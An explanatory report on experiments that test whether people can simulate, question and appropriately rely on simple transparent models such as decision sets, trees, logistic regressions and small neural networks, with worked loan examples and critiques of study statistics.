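# Human decision making with simple transparent models: what experiments have found

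## What does it mean to show someone the model itself?

A predictive model turns facts about a case into a forecast or a recommendation, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a defendant will be arrested again, or what an apartment will sell for. Many models are far too large for anyone to read, but some fit on half a page, so the person making the decision can follow every step from the facts to the answer. Researchers have run experiments to test whether people can work out a small model's predictions by hand, whether they notice bad ones, and how much they let the model change their own judgement. In this report, a transparent model is one whose full workings the user sees, and a black box is one that shows the user only the inputs and the output, even if the hidden part is simple.

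### One lending rule, written six ways

A hypothetical lender approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: sufficient income (A), no missed payments (B), and two years in the same job (C).

One way to write this down is a decision set, an unordered collection of if-then rules:

- If A and B, approve.
- If A and C, approve.
- If B and C, approve.

An applicant whom no rule covers gets the default answer, which here is refusal. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) adds a tie-breaking procedure for cases that several rules cover. On the paper's datasets, the default or the tie-breaker decided between 14% and 22% of cases, so the visible rules were not quite the whole model. The loan rules never conflict, because all three lead to approval. They can be joined by "or" into one formula: (A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C). This form, an "or" of several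 "ands", is called disjunctive normal form (DNF).

A rule list has an order, and each rule applies only if all the earlier ones failed:

1. If A and B, approve.
2. Else if neither A nor B, refuse.
3. Else if C, approve.
4. Else refuse.

The earlier lines limit line 3 to cases where exactly one of A and B holds. Read alone, line 3 wrongly suggests that two years in a job is enough for a loan. Lakkaraju and colleagues criticize rule lists in general for this, and the mistake is easy to make in practice. A list for Titanic passengers in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015) first gives adult males a 21% chance of survival, then continues "else if 3rd class" with 44%, which covers only women and children.

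A decision tree is a branching series of questions. For the loan, the tree checks A, then B. It approves the applicant if both hold and refuses if neither holds. If only one holds, it checks C and approves only if C holds. A tree that started with C would look different but approve the same people. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) gives a procedure that reduces all such equivalent trees to a single formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF).

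The remaining forms use arithmetic. Let each letter equal 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. A score function adds up points and compares the total with a cut-off, here A + B + C ≥ 2. Physicians have developed hundreds of scores of this kind, as Rudin notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). A logistic regression also multiplies each input by a weight and adds up, but then converts the sum into a probability:

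$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2(A+B+C)-3)}}$$

The weights are all 2, and the lender approves when p is above 0.5. One condition gives 0.27 and two give 0.73. A neural network puts one or more intermediate calculations, called hidden nodes, between the inputs and the output. With a single hidden node h, the loan rule becomes

$$h = \max(0,\ A+B+C-1), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2h-1)}}$$

The node stays at zero until the applicant meets a second condition. Only eight kinds of applicant exist, so it is possible to check every one:

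| Conditions met | Rules of the set that apply | Deciding line of the list | Conditions checked in the tree | Score | Regression p | Network p | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 2 | A, B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.27 | refuse |
| A | none | 4 | A, B, C | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | refuse |
| B | none | 4 | A, B, C | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | refuse |
| C | none | 2 | A, B | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | refuse |
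| A, B | A and B | 1 | A, B | 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | approve |
| A, C | A and C | 3 | A, B, C | 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | approve |
| B, C | B and C | 3 | A, B, C | 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | approve |
| A, B, C | all three | 1 | A, B | 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | approve |

All six forms approve the same four kinds of applicant. The probabilities differ in one row, where someone who meets no condition gets 0.05 from the regression and 0.27 from the network. An experimenter who displayed those probabilities would be comparing two slightly different models, but displaying only "approve" or "refuse" would make it a comparison of two ways of writing the same model.

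### Showing a model and explaining one

Now suppose the lender keeps its rule secret, and an outsider who has seen its decisions fits a simpler rule to them, which is to approve anyone who has missed no payments. The simpler rule gives the same decision as the lender's for six of the eight kinds of applicant. It gives a different decision for applicants who meet only B and for those who meet only A and C.

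A post-hoc explanation is a second model that imitates the first. Rudin's main objection is that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. A user can't tell whether it is wrong about the particular case they face. Even an explanation that closely matches the original's predictions can give the wrong reasons for them. Her example is the prediction of re-arrest in the United States, where age and criminal history correlate with race. An explanation could use race to reproduce the predictions well, although the original model never used it. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

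COMPAS also shows why the definition of a black box should not mention complexity. Rudin judges from its documentation that COMPAS would count as interpretable if its owner published it.

Most later work on what counts as seeing how a model works starts from a test in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Whether a model passes depends on its size as much as its type. Lipton concludes that linear models, rules and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since a deep enough tree is harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also notes that a tree's "size" can mean either the size of the whole diagram or the length of the path for one case, which can be short even when the diagram is enormous.

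Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's definition and limits the depth of its trees to satisfy it. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) explicitly defines interpretability relative to the user. It calls a model interpretable to a user if the user, reasoning from the same facts in human terms, always reaches the same conclusion as the model. By this definition, the same six lines of rules could be interpretable to a loan officer but not to a child.

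### The hope, and some reasons to doubt it

People wanted transparent models because they expected them to improve decisions. Lakkaraju and colleagues wrote that interpretability lets experts in medicine, justice and education critique a model, refine it and eventually trust it. Rudin puts more weight on catching errors. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, so if clerks independently mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, and with a transparent model they could see it. As an alternative, she presents a three-rule list that uses only age, sex and prior offences, and reports that it is about as accurate.

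Lipton retells a similar medical case. A model for pneumonia patients gave those with asthma a lower risk of death, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If hospitals had used the model to decide whom to treat first, they would have held back the care that kept these patients alive. A doctor who could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have a chance to object.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) state a testable hope that people should follow the model when it is correct and depart from it when it makes a mistake. They declined to predict whether transparency would make people more or less likely to follow a model that was badly wrong. Someone who understands a model may be better able to correct it, but may also follow it more because its reasoning now looks familiar. I see no way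 to settle this by argument, and neither did they, so they ran experiments.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) point out in *No silver bullet* that a path through a tree can include conditions that aren't needed for the decision. In the loan tree, an applicant who meets B and C but not A gets a loan, and the path reads "insufficient income, no missed payments, two years in the job, approve". The low income plays no part in the approval, since B and C suffice. Larger trees can have many more superfluous conditions, and readers can't easily pick them out. Removing them leaves a minimal reason for the decision. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) show in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that minimal reasons can be hard to compute even with full access to the model, and that some kinds are harder to compute for decision sets than for trees. Superfluous conditions matter to an applicant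 who asks why, but less to an officer who only wants to know what the tree will output, because they don't change the answer. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev still see a case for these models, since in practice software can extract the minimal reasons quickly.

### Four things to ask of a person

Here f(x) is the model's answer to case x, and y is the truth, such as whether the borrower would repay. An applicant might meet A and B but not C.

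In a simulation task, the participant sees x and the model and has to give f(x), which here is "approve". In a what-if question, the participant also learns f(x) and has to say whether it would change under a stated alteration. For example, the model would no longer approve this applicant if they had missed a payment. For a counterfactual change, the participant has to find an alteration that flips the answer, and here removing either A or B works. For the final decision, the participant chooses whether to lend, and the experimenter marks that choice against y.

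Papers use different names for these tasks. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed "forward simulation" and "counterfactual simulation", in which people look for a change to the input that would give a different output. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses "counterfactual" for what this report calls a what-if question, and adds a verification task, in which people check a proposed answer. Two papers can therefore both report accuracy on "counterfactuals" but have measured different skills.

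Answering a what-if question takes one check, but finding a change that would alter the model's decision requires a search. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, describe this search as inverse reasoning, and they let participants change only one input to keep it manageable. The form of the model still affects how easy the search is. A reader of the loan score can see at once that an applicant with one point needs one more, but a reader of the tree has to look for a nearby branch that ends in a different decision. No single change works for an applicant who meets none of the conditions.

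The gap between simulating the model and making the final decision is wider. A participant who simulates the model perfectly and copies the result will repeat all of its errors. To catch an error, the participant needs knowledge from outside the model, for instance that the applicant's employer is about to close. Seeing the rule helps only if the participant notices that it leaves out such information.

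People who are shown a model may also pay little attention to it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* that people have to study a system when asked to predict its output, but may not bother when they have their own decision to make. In their experiments on the fat content of meals, results from the prediction task did not carry over to the decision task. The systems displayed example pictures or lists of ingredients rather than whole models, but the same argument applies to whole models.

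The simpler tasks, simulation and what-if questions, are still useful. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) treat people's ability to do both as the minimum for calling a model interpretable. They give the example of a defence attorney who wants to verify a client's risk score (simulation) and argue about how a small correction to the record would change it (a what-if question).

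### Too much reliance and too little

Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the model's prediction. The usual definitions of too much and too little reliance apply to individual cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that using these definitions means judging people by what they could not have known. Suppose a loan officer disagrees with the model on 100 applications. The model is right on 70 of them, but the officer cannot tell from the files which 70. The officer's best policy is to follow the model every time, even though that means accepting 30 bad recommendations. If the officer instead follows it on 70 applications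 picked at random and overrules it on the rest, they make 58 correct decisions on average, 49 from following and 9 from overruling. Counted case by case, the officer accepted 21 of the 30 bad recommendations and rejected only 21 of the 70 good ones, so they seem to rely on the model too much, even though following it more often would have produced better decisions.

Guo and colleagues therefore define the level of reliance as a probability, taken only over cases where the person and the model disagree:

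$$\gamma = \Pr[\text{final decision} = \text{model's answer} \mid \text{model's answer} \neq \text{person's own answer}]$$

A person overrelies if they follow the model more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would, and underrelies if they follow it less often. This definition treats choosing the wrong cases to follow as a separate failing, because two people can follow the model equally often but differ in how well they choose when to follow it. To apply the definition, the experimenter must know what each person would have answered alone. Researchers also use another definition of overreliance, and a result stated under one may not hold under the other.

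### Why hold the predictions fixed?

Suppose one group of loan officers sees a decision tree and another sees a neural network, and the two models recommend approving different applicants. Any difference between the groups then has at least two possible causes. The officers may have reacted to the form of the model, or one model's recommendations may have been better.

Rewriting a model to make it more readable often creates this problem unintentionally. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) reduces financial equations step by step to rules, scorecards and plain tallies, and treats each step as a loss of information that researchers should measure. The loan example avoids this problem only because its conditions count equally. If income were worth two points and the cut-off stayed at two, an applicant who met only the income condition would qualify for a loan, but a tally requiring "at least two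 conditions" would wrongly reject them.

The cleanest experiments give everyone the same predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. They varied whether participants saw its coefficients and whether it used two inputs or eight. The two models' rounded predictions matched for every apartment in the test, and all participants saw all eight facts about each apartment, even when the model used only two. Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, also kept the predictions the same but varied the logical form, showing one model either as a DNF rule or as a score function.

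This design deliberately takes accuracy out of the comparison, so a lender can't use it to judge whether a small model predicts well enough to use. The displays also differ in how much there is to read, since eight visible coefficients put more numbers on the screen than a black box does. A difference in behaviour may therefore come from the extra numbers rather than from anything people understood about the model.

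## Can people work through a tree, a logistic regression or a small neural network by hand?

In 2019 Slack and colleagues tested Lipton's idea of simulatability with 1,000 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for online studies. Each person got a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. For each model, they worked out its Yes or No answer for a given set of numbers. Then one of the numbers changed and they had to give the new answer.

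The participants had at least a high-school education and earned $3.50 each, an average of $6.37 an hour, so the six answers took roughly half an hour. Slack and colleagues analysed 930 of the 1,000, excluding people who got a simple addition wrong or said at the end that they hadn't answered to the best of their ability. Judging by participants' emails, many in the second group had worked hard but lacked confidence, so excluding them may have raised the scores slightly.

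### The models and the worksheets

The inputs were letters, so nobody could use what they knew about loans or medicine. For each dataset, the researchers drew 10,000 random points and labelled them Yes or No according to whether one coordinate was negative. They then rotated the points so that the label depended on all the inputs, but left one dataset unrotated in the hope of getting very easy models. According to the paper's text, the datasets had two, four or eight inputs, though the sample worksheet for logistic regression has five. Every trained model was at least 99% accurate, so the three kinds of model made nearly the same predictions.

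Participants saw the tree as an ordinary flow chart. For the logistic regression they got a fill-in-the-blank worksheet. They multiplied each input by the number printed next to it, added up the results, added a constant, and typed the total t into a formula in Google's search bar:

$$\frac{1}{1+2.7^{-t}}$$

A result above 0.5 meant Yes. The 2.7 in the formula approximates e, which doesn't change the answer because the result is above 0.5 whenever t is positive. Anyone who noticed this could have skipped the formula. For the network, participants filled in a similar worksheet for every node, with one page per layer, and used the results from each page as the inputs on the next.

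The what-if question came without a new worksheet. Participants could look back at their earlier calculations for the regression and the network, but they had to decide for themselves what to redo. They also started from their first answer, which might be wrong. Someone who wrongly calculated Yes and then correctly judged that the change made no difference got both questions wrong.

### A network worked through by hand

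Slack and colleagues reproduce one network in full, with the inputs a = −85 and b = −17. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant. If the total is negative, the node outputs zero. The table shows the whole calculation for these inputs, then again for the what-if question, in which a changes to −89.

| Node | Calculation | Total, a = −85 | Passed on | Total, a = −89 | Passed on |
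|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | −2.42a + 0b + 0.84 | 206.54 | 206.54 | 216.22 | 216.22 |
| g | −0.21a + 0.05b − 0.58 | 16.42 | 16.42 | 17.26 | 17.26 |
| h | 1.32a + 0.06b + 0.31 | −112.91 | 0 | −118.19 | 0 |
| j | 0f + 0g + 0h − 0.83 | −0.83 | 0 | −0.83 | 0 |
| k | −1.02f − 0.89g + 0.81h + 4.09 | −221.19 | 0 | −231.82 | 0 |
| l | −0.39f − 0.23g + 0.31h − 0.73 | −85.06 | 0 | −89.03 | 0 |
| Output | 0j + 2k + 0.57l − 4.78 | −4.78 | No | −4.78 | No |

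When a = −85, all three nodes in the second layer output zero, so only the constant, −4.78, is left in the last line. The formula converts this to a probability just under 0.01, so the answer is No.

Lowering a to −89 makes f and g larger. Both have negative weights in k and l, so the sums at those two nodes fall further below zero. The nodes still output zero, and the final total doesn't change. A participant who noticed this could answer the what-if question without any arithmetic, while others had up to 18 multiplications to redo.

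If b stays at −17 and we try other whole numbers for a, the output is Yes whenever a is zero or more and No whenever a is negative. All the arithmetic only checks whether a is negative. The network probably comes from the unrotated dataset, where this is the true rule, and a tree could express it with one question. Somebody could fill in every blank on the worksheet correctly without discovering the rule. A correct answer is therefore fairly weak evidence that a person understands the model, and the what-if question is a better test.

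The paper describes a network with a single hidden layer of three nodes, but the worksheets have two such layers. One layer would require 9 multiplications instead of 18, so the discrepancy affects any claim about how much work the participants did.

### How many people got it right

Slack and colleagues chose test cases so that the correct answer was Yes half the time, both before and after the input changed, and so that the answer itself changed half the time. Someone guessing at random would therefore, on average, get half of the simulations right, half of the what-if questions right, and both right in a quarter of cases.

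| Out of 930 people | Simulation | What-if question | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |
| Expected from guessing | 465 (50%) | 465 (50%) | about 233 (25%) |

These scores overstate how many people could follow the models, because guessing alone would get about half the answers right. If everyone who couldn't do a task guessed at random, then about 54% of people could simulate the tree, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the network, and 7% could answer the what-if question about the network. These estimates are crude, since someone who slips with the calculator isn't guessing at random, but they give a better sense of how many people were following the model.

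Slack and colleagues conclude that decision trees and logistic regressions are locally interpretable and neural networks are not. They count a model as interpretable if people do significantly better than guessing on both tasks. This is a low standard, and logistic regression meets it even though more than half of participants got at least one of the two answers wrong.

The evidence for a difference between the regression and the network is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. People were not significantly better at simulating the regression than the network. The researchers had considered 28 statistical tests and multiplied every p-value by 28 to guard against chance findings. This raised the p-value for that comparison from about 0.05 to 1.3, which would be impossible for an uncorrected p-value. Whether people did significantly better than guessing on the network's what-if question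 also depends on the correction, since the p-value is about 0.03 without it and 0.78 with it. Probably a few people could answer that question, but not many. The tree's lead over both other models is large enough to remain significant after any such correction.

### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues also wanted a number that would predict how hard a model is to follow, to avoid running a new experiment for every model. They ran each model as a computer program and counted the arithmetic operations and true-or-false checks it needed for one prediction.

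At each branch of a tree, the program performs three operations: it looks up an input, checks whether it has reached the end of the tree, and compares the input with a threshold. In the paper's examples, a path with five branches takes 17 operations and a path with ten takes 32, which fits the formula 3d + 2 for a path of d branches. The count depends on the case as well as on the tree, because different cases can follow paths of different lengths.

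People took longer on both tasks as the number of operations rose. Their accuracy fell clearly with trees, but showed no clear trend with logistic regressions or networks. The number of operations is also a crude way to compare different kinds of model, because multiplying −2.42 by −85 and checking whether a is below 10 each count as one operation.

With practice, people can work through small trees quickly. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), participants used a tree to classify cases as hostile or non-hostile in two-minute rounds. Each case took them four or five levels deep, or 14 to 17 operations by the formula above. Their rates of hits and false alarms roughly fitted a simple model in which a person spends 12 seconds on each case (two to three seconds per question), classifies ten cases with the tree in each round,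 and guesses the rest. Lack of time, rather than trouble reading the tree, seems to have limited their performance.

### Was it the tree, the flow chart or the lack of arithmetic?

The tree had several advantages in the 2019 experiment. It was shown as a flow chart, while the other two models were shown as worksheets. It also required comparisons, and the others required multiplying decimals. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each model together with its display. People might have done better with a logistic regression drawn as a bar chart, and worse with a tree written out as a page of nested conditions.

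Slack and colleagues note that every network in their study took more operations than any logistic regression, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the amount of work. The trees offer a cleaner comparison because they all had the same kind of display. Accuracy still fell on longer paths, so the amount of work evidently matters, at least for trees.

The design put trees at a disadvantage in one respect. The boundary between Yes and No in the rotated data is a slanted straight line (or a flat surface, with more inputs). A logistic regression can describe this boundary exactly, but a tree that checks one input at a time has to approximate it with a staircase, which takes many checks. Trees still won, and their lead could be larger on data that suit them, with a few natural thresholds.

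The regression and the network shared a style of worksheet, so the display explains less of the difference between them. Their results were close on simulation and further apart on the what-if question, which fits how the two models work. In a regression, adjusting one input changes the total by that input's weight times the adjustment, so a person can correct the old total with one multiplication. In a network, the change spreads to every node in the next layer, and some of those nodes may switch on or off. This difference is harder to see during simulation because the worksheet turns both models into a list of small steps.

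Most later work has not addressed the confound. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people looked at situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man and inferred which move a decision tree would choose, over four trials. The researchers measured accuracy, response time and trust, but they used only one tree in one game, so the study can't show whether another form of model would be easier. Bin Rawshan and colleagues did compare rules with weights directly.

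### The same weight can have different effects

All the questions in the 2019 experiment had Yes or No answers, so participants did not have to work with the most awkward part of a logistic regression, the curve that turns the total into a probability. Because of this curve, meeting a second condition in the lender's regression raises p by 46 percentage points, about twice as much as meeting a first or a third, even though all three conditions have the same weight.

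*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with Alice, whose predicted risk is 0.10, and Bob, whose predicted risk is 0.25. Both want to know how their risk would change if they increased an input by one unit, and both learn that the input's weight is 1.61.

A weight β is usually interpreted to mean that one more unit multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by e^β. Here the weight is 1.61, so the odds are multiplied by 5. Alice starts with a risk of 0.1, so her odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. They rise to 0.556, which is a risk of 0.357. The same steps take Bob's risk from 0.25 to 0.625. If a risk of 0.5 or more counts as high, the change makes Bob high-risk and leaves Alice low-risk. Neither of them could have worked this out from the weight without doing the conversion.

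### Replacing the curve with a straight line

The proposed remedy first appeared in *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) under the name of linearised additive models. An additive model adds up a separate contribution from each input, and a logistic regression is the simplest case. Linearising it means replacing the curve with a straight line that is flat at both ends:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d}{2\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 2.6$$

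A person can approximate a logistic regression's predicted probability with a straight line by dividing all the weights by about 5.2 and adding a half to the weighted sum. Results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. The scaling factor, α, is chosen to minimise the squared gap between the line and the logistic curve. It is the same for every model, so no model needs retraining.

Alice's and Bob's weight of 1.61 becomes 0.31, so one more unit adds 31 percentage points to each person's risk. Dervovic and colleagues add this to the original risks and get 0.41 for Alice and 0.56 for Bob. The new model would also change their starting risks slightly, to about 0.08 and 0.29, but Bob would still end up high-risk and Alice wouldn't.

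A weakness of linearising is that it can turn very low or very high probabilities into 0 or 1. In the lender's regression, applicants who meet zero, one, two or three conditions get linearised probabilities of 0, 0.31, 0.69 and 1, whereas the original model gave 0.05 and 0.95 at the two ends. This happens whenever the original probability is below about 7% or above about 93%. *Rethinking Log Odds* warns about this and suggests stopping the line a little short of 0 and 1.

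### What practitioners could do with the weights

Dervovic and colleagues tested whether the straight line helps people by sending a questionnaire to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JP Morgan. Of the 46 who replied, 36 completed the training examples and answered enough questions to be included in the analysis. Unlike the participants on Prolific, they worked with models for a living.

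Each of six scenarios showed the weights of two models, each with two inputs, a starting case, and both models' outputs for it. Model B was a logistic regression and Model A was its linearised version, but participants weren't told what kind of models they were. One input then changed. For each model, participants said whether the output would go up or down, and then by how much: about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, or "I don't know". The instructions suggested going by intuition, though calculators were allowed.

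In one scenario, the first input increases by 3.455. Multiplying this by the input's weight in Model A, 0.058, gives the correct change in output, 0.20. The same method fails for Model B, where the weight is 0.301 and the product is 1.04, which is too large to be a change in probability. The correct change is 0.13, from 0.088 to 0.214. In another scenario, the weights and the increase are the same but the starting case is different, and Model B's output rises by about 0.17. The best option for Model B is then "around 0.2" instead of "around 0.1", while the answer for Model A stays the same.

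Participants were far better at judging the size of the change with the linearised model than with the logistic regression. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates was 23 to 50 percentage points. For the logistic regression, "I don't know" was the most common response, followed by wrong answers, and only a few answers were correct. Participants seem to have been stuck and mostly aware of it, rather than misled, although Dervovic and colleagues describe the weights of logistic models as misleading. Multiplying the weight by the change in the input gave them a number that wasn't among the options.

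The gap was much smaller, between 3 and 16 points, when participants had to give the direction of the change. They only needed the sign of the weight to answer, and the signs are the same in both models, so it is a bit odd that there was any gap. One possible cause is that the questions about Model A always came first, which could have left people more tired or less patient for Model B. This might also have inflated the gap in the other task, though hardly enough to explain all of it.

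Participants barely noticed the improvement. When asked which model was easier to reason about, most participants chose neither, 13 chose the linearised model and one chose the logistic regression. People could evidently use the linearised model's weights correctly without feeling that they understood them.

The result weakens a common argument for calling linear models transparent. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* counts them as transparent in one respect because the size and sign of each weight directly indicate an input's contribution. In a logistic regression, this is true of the weighted sum, before the logistic curve converts it to a probability. People who have to reason about probabilities can still use the sign easily but not the size, even if they have modelling experience.

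### What the straight line costs

Dervovic and colleagues compared the original and linearised models on 24 credit and bankruptcy datasets. They measured classification by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Linearising did not measurably lower AUC for a plain logistic regression, and lowered it by about 0.003 for two more elaborate additive models. The loss is small because the line rises wherever the curve rises, so it keeps everyone in the same order, except for people at the flat ends, who become tied.

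Calibration worsened a little more. A model is well calibrated if, among the people it gives a 20% risk, about 20% default. The average calibration error changed by around 0.005 and the largest error in any probability band by around 0.03. For plain logistic regression, neither change was statistically significant.

Linearising had a large effect on one group of datasets, which these averages don't show. On the loans from Lending Club, an online lender, the linearised versions of the more elaborate models gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1 in about 80% of cases. For those borrowers, the weights can't be read as promised, because the output is on the flat part of the line, where an input can change quite a lot without affecting it. Lending Club data also make up 13 of the 24 datasets, each a different slice of the same records, and five more are successive years of data on Polish companies.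 The evidence that linearising does little harm therefore comes from fewer than 24 independent sources.

### When each weight becomes a curve

Many additive models use a curve for each input instead of a single weight, which lets them describe effects that rise and then fall. Researchers usually count these models as transparent too. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) urge caution about this in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, because different sets of curves can produce the same predictions. For example, if two inputs always rise and fall together, part of one curve can move into the other without changing any prediction. A person may then simulate the model perfectly and still be wrong to conclude that one input matters more than the other.

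Interacting inputs cause another difficulty. For example, bicycle rentals peak at commuting times on working days but around midday on days off, so a single curve for the hour averages the two patterns. The usual solution is to add a heat map for each pair of interacting inputs. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes drawing two curves for the hour instead, one for each kind of day. In a study, 25 people used both displays and answered questions more accurately from the curves than from the heat maps.

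These curves can mislead a reader answering a what-if question. In the bicycle model, temperature matters during the day but barely at night, so it has separate curves for different hours. Moving the hour past the point where the curves switch therefore also changes the contribution of temperature. A dotted line and an arrow mark that point on the plot, but a reader who follows only the curve for the hour will miss the change in temperature's contribution.

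## What makes a decision set slow or hard to use?

A person using a decision tree follows one path and can ignore the rest of the diagram, while a person using a decision set has to scan the rules for one that covers the case. Counting a computer's operations, as Slack and colleagues did, may therefore be a poor guide to how long the reader will take. Researchers at Harvard and Google wrote decision sets by hand, made them more complicated in specific ways, and timed people using them.

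The researchers tested this in two studies. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) asked 600 people one kind of question. In the 2019 study, Lage and colleagues asked 900 people three kinds. That study also appeared as a conference paper, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). All the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Those in the 2019 study earned $3 for about 19 minutes of work.

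### Choosing dinner for an alien

Participants read that a machine learning system had studied some aliens and worked out what each one likes to eat in different settings. In a parallel version, the aliens had symptoms and the system had worked out which drugs to give them. Nobody knows what aliens eat, so participants had to rely on the rules. Every question introduced a new alien, to discourage people from carrying anything over from the last one. One of the researchers' examples has two lines:

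- calm or nodding and sunny → spices or vegetables and grains
- rainy and grumpy or calm → dairy or vegetables

Both sides of each line are in disjunctive normal form, so "and" is applied before "or". The first line applies to an alien who is calm, or who is nodding in sunny weather. That alien will accept spices, or vegetables together with grains. A dictionary on the same screen listed the foods in each category, such as bagels, rice and pasta under grains.

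Suppose an alien is nodding and grumpy, and the weather is sunny. In the simulation task, the participant has to recommend something the alien would like. The first line applies and the second doesn't, so spices would be a correct answer, and so would vegetables with grains.

In the verification task, the participant sees a suggested meal, such as rice and carrots, and decides whether it would satisfy the alien. Rice and carrots would, because rice is a grain and carrots are vegetables.

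The what-if question asks whether the alien's satisfaction with the rice and carrots would change if the weather were rainy instead of sunny. The first line no longer applies, but the second now does, because it is rainy and the alien is grumpy. The second line requires dairy or vegetables, and the meal contains carrots, so the alien is still satisfied and the answer is no. Someone who noticed only that a different line applied might well say yes. In the 2019 study the change always moved the case to a new line, so participants couldn't skip checking the meal against that line.

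### Size, repetition and new concepts

In each domain, three experiments each varied a different kind of complexity. The first varied size. In 2019 the sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each output had 2 or 5 terms. The researchers lengthened the outputs rather than the conditions because people could skim the conditions for words that described their alien, but had to read the outputs in full.

Another experiment varied repetition, meaning how often the facts about the alien appeared in the rules. In the example above, "calm" appears in both lines, so anyone with a calm alien has to look at both. The 2019 sets all had six lines, and each fact appeared between two and five times.

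The remaining experiment introduced new concepts, which the researchers call cognitive chunks. A cognitive chunk is a combination of conditions that can recur in the rules. It can have a name, as in this example from Narayanan and colleagues:

- checking the news or coughing → windy
- weekend and windy → fruit and grains

Or the rule can spell out the combination without naming it:

- weekend and (checking the news or coughing) → fruit and grains

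The 2019 sets contained one, three or five such concepts, either all named or all unnamed. Participants needed every concept to reach the answer, so they couldn't save time by skipping definitions.

Each person took part in only one experiment but answered questions at every level of complexity. The researchers subtracted each person's average time from their time on each answer, so the results compare people with themselves. They used only the times for correct answers.

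### How many seconds each complication cost

The table gives the estimated change in response time in seconds. The 2018 figures come from verification questions only, and the 2019 figures come from all three tasks together.

| Change to the decision set | 2019, medicine | 2019, recipes | 2018, medicine | 2018, recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 | +3.3 | +3.8 |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 | +1.6 | +1.7 | +1.3 |
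| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 | +4.6 | +8.4 |
| Concepts left unnamed | −13.0 | −7.9 | −11.8 | −15.3 |
| One more repetition | +1.9 | +0.9 | +2.1 | +2.4 |

Lage and colleagues conclude that new concepts matter most, then size, and that repetition has relatively little effect. This holds over the ranges they tested. Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, going from 2 lines to 10 added 8 or 9 seconds, and going from two repetitions to five added between 3 and 6 seconds, an increase they couldn't distinguish from zero.

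The order of the first two is less certain than it looks, because each extra line added about three times as much time in 2018 as in 2019. At the 2018 rates, going from 2 lines to 10 adds 26 to 30 seconds, about as much as four more concepts. It isn't clear why extra lines added less time in 2019. Each fact about the alien appeared three times that year however long the set was, so perhaps people could skip most of the extra lines.

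Repetition probably slows people down by a second or two each time. All four estimates of the effect are positive, and the one for recipes was statistically significant in 2018.

Lage and colleagues corrected for the 66 tests they ran, so a p-value had to be below about 0.0008 to count as significant. Both versions of the paper say that lines and output terms significantly affected response time only in the recipe domain, but in the table these effects are significant only in the medical domain. The p-value for lines is about 0.00001 for medicine and 0.003 for recipes, and for output terms it is 0.00007 for medicine and 0.04 for recipes. If the tables are right, three other statements in the text also name the wrong domain, including one that people preferred unnamed concepts only in the recipe domain. Someone probably swapped the two labels, either in the text or in the tables. The figures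 above follow the tables. The mistake hardly affects the conclusions, since the estimates for the two domains are close, but the study is not evidence that rule length matters more for medicine than for food, or the reverse.

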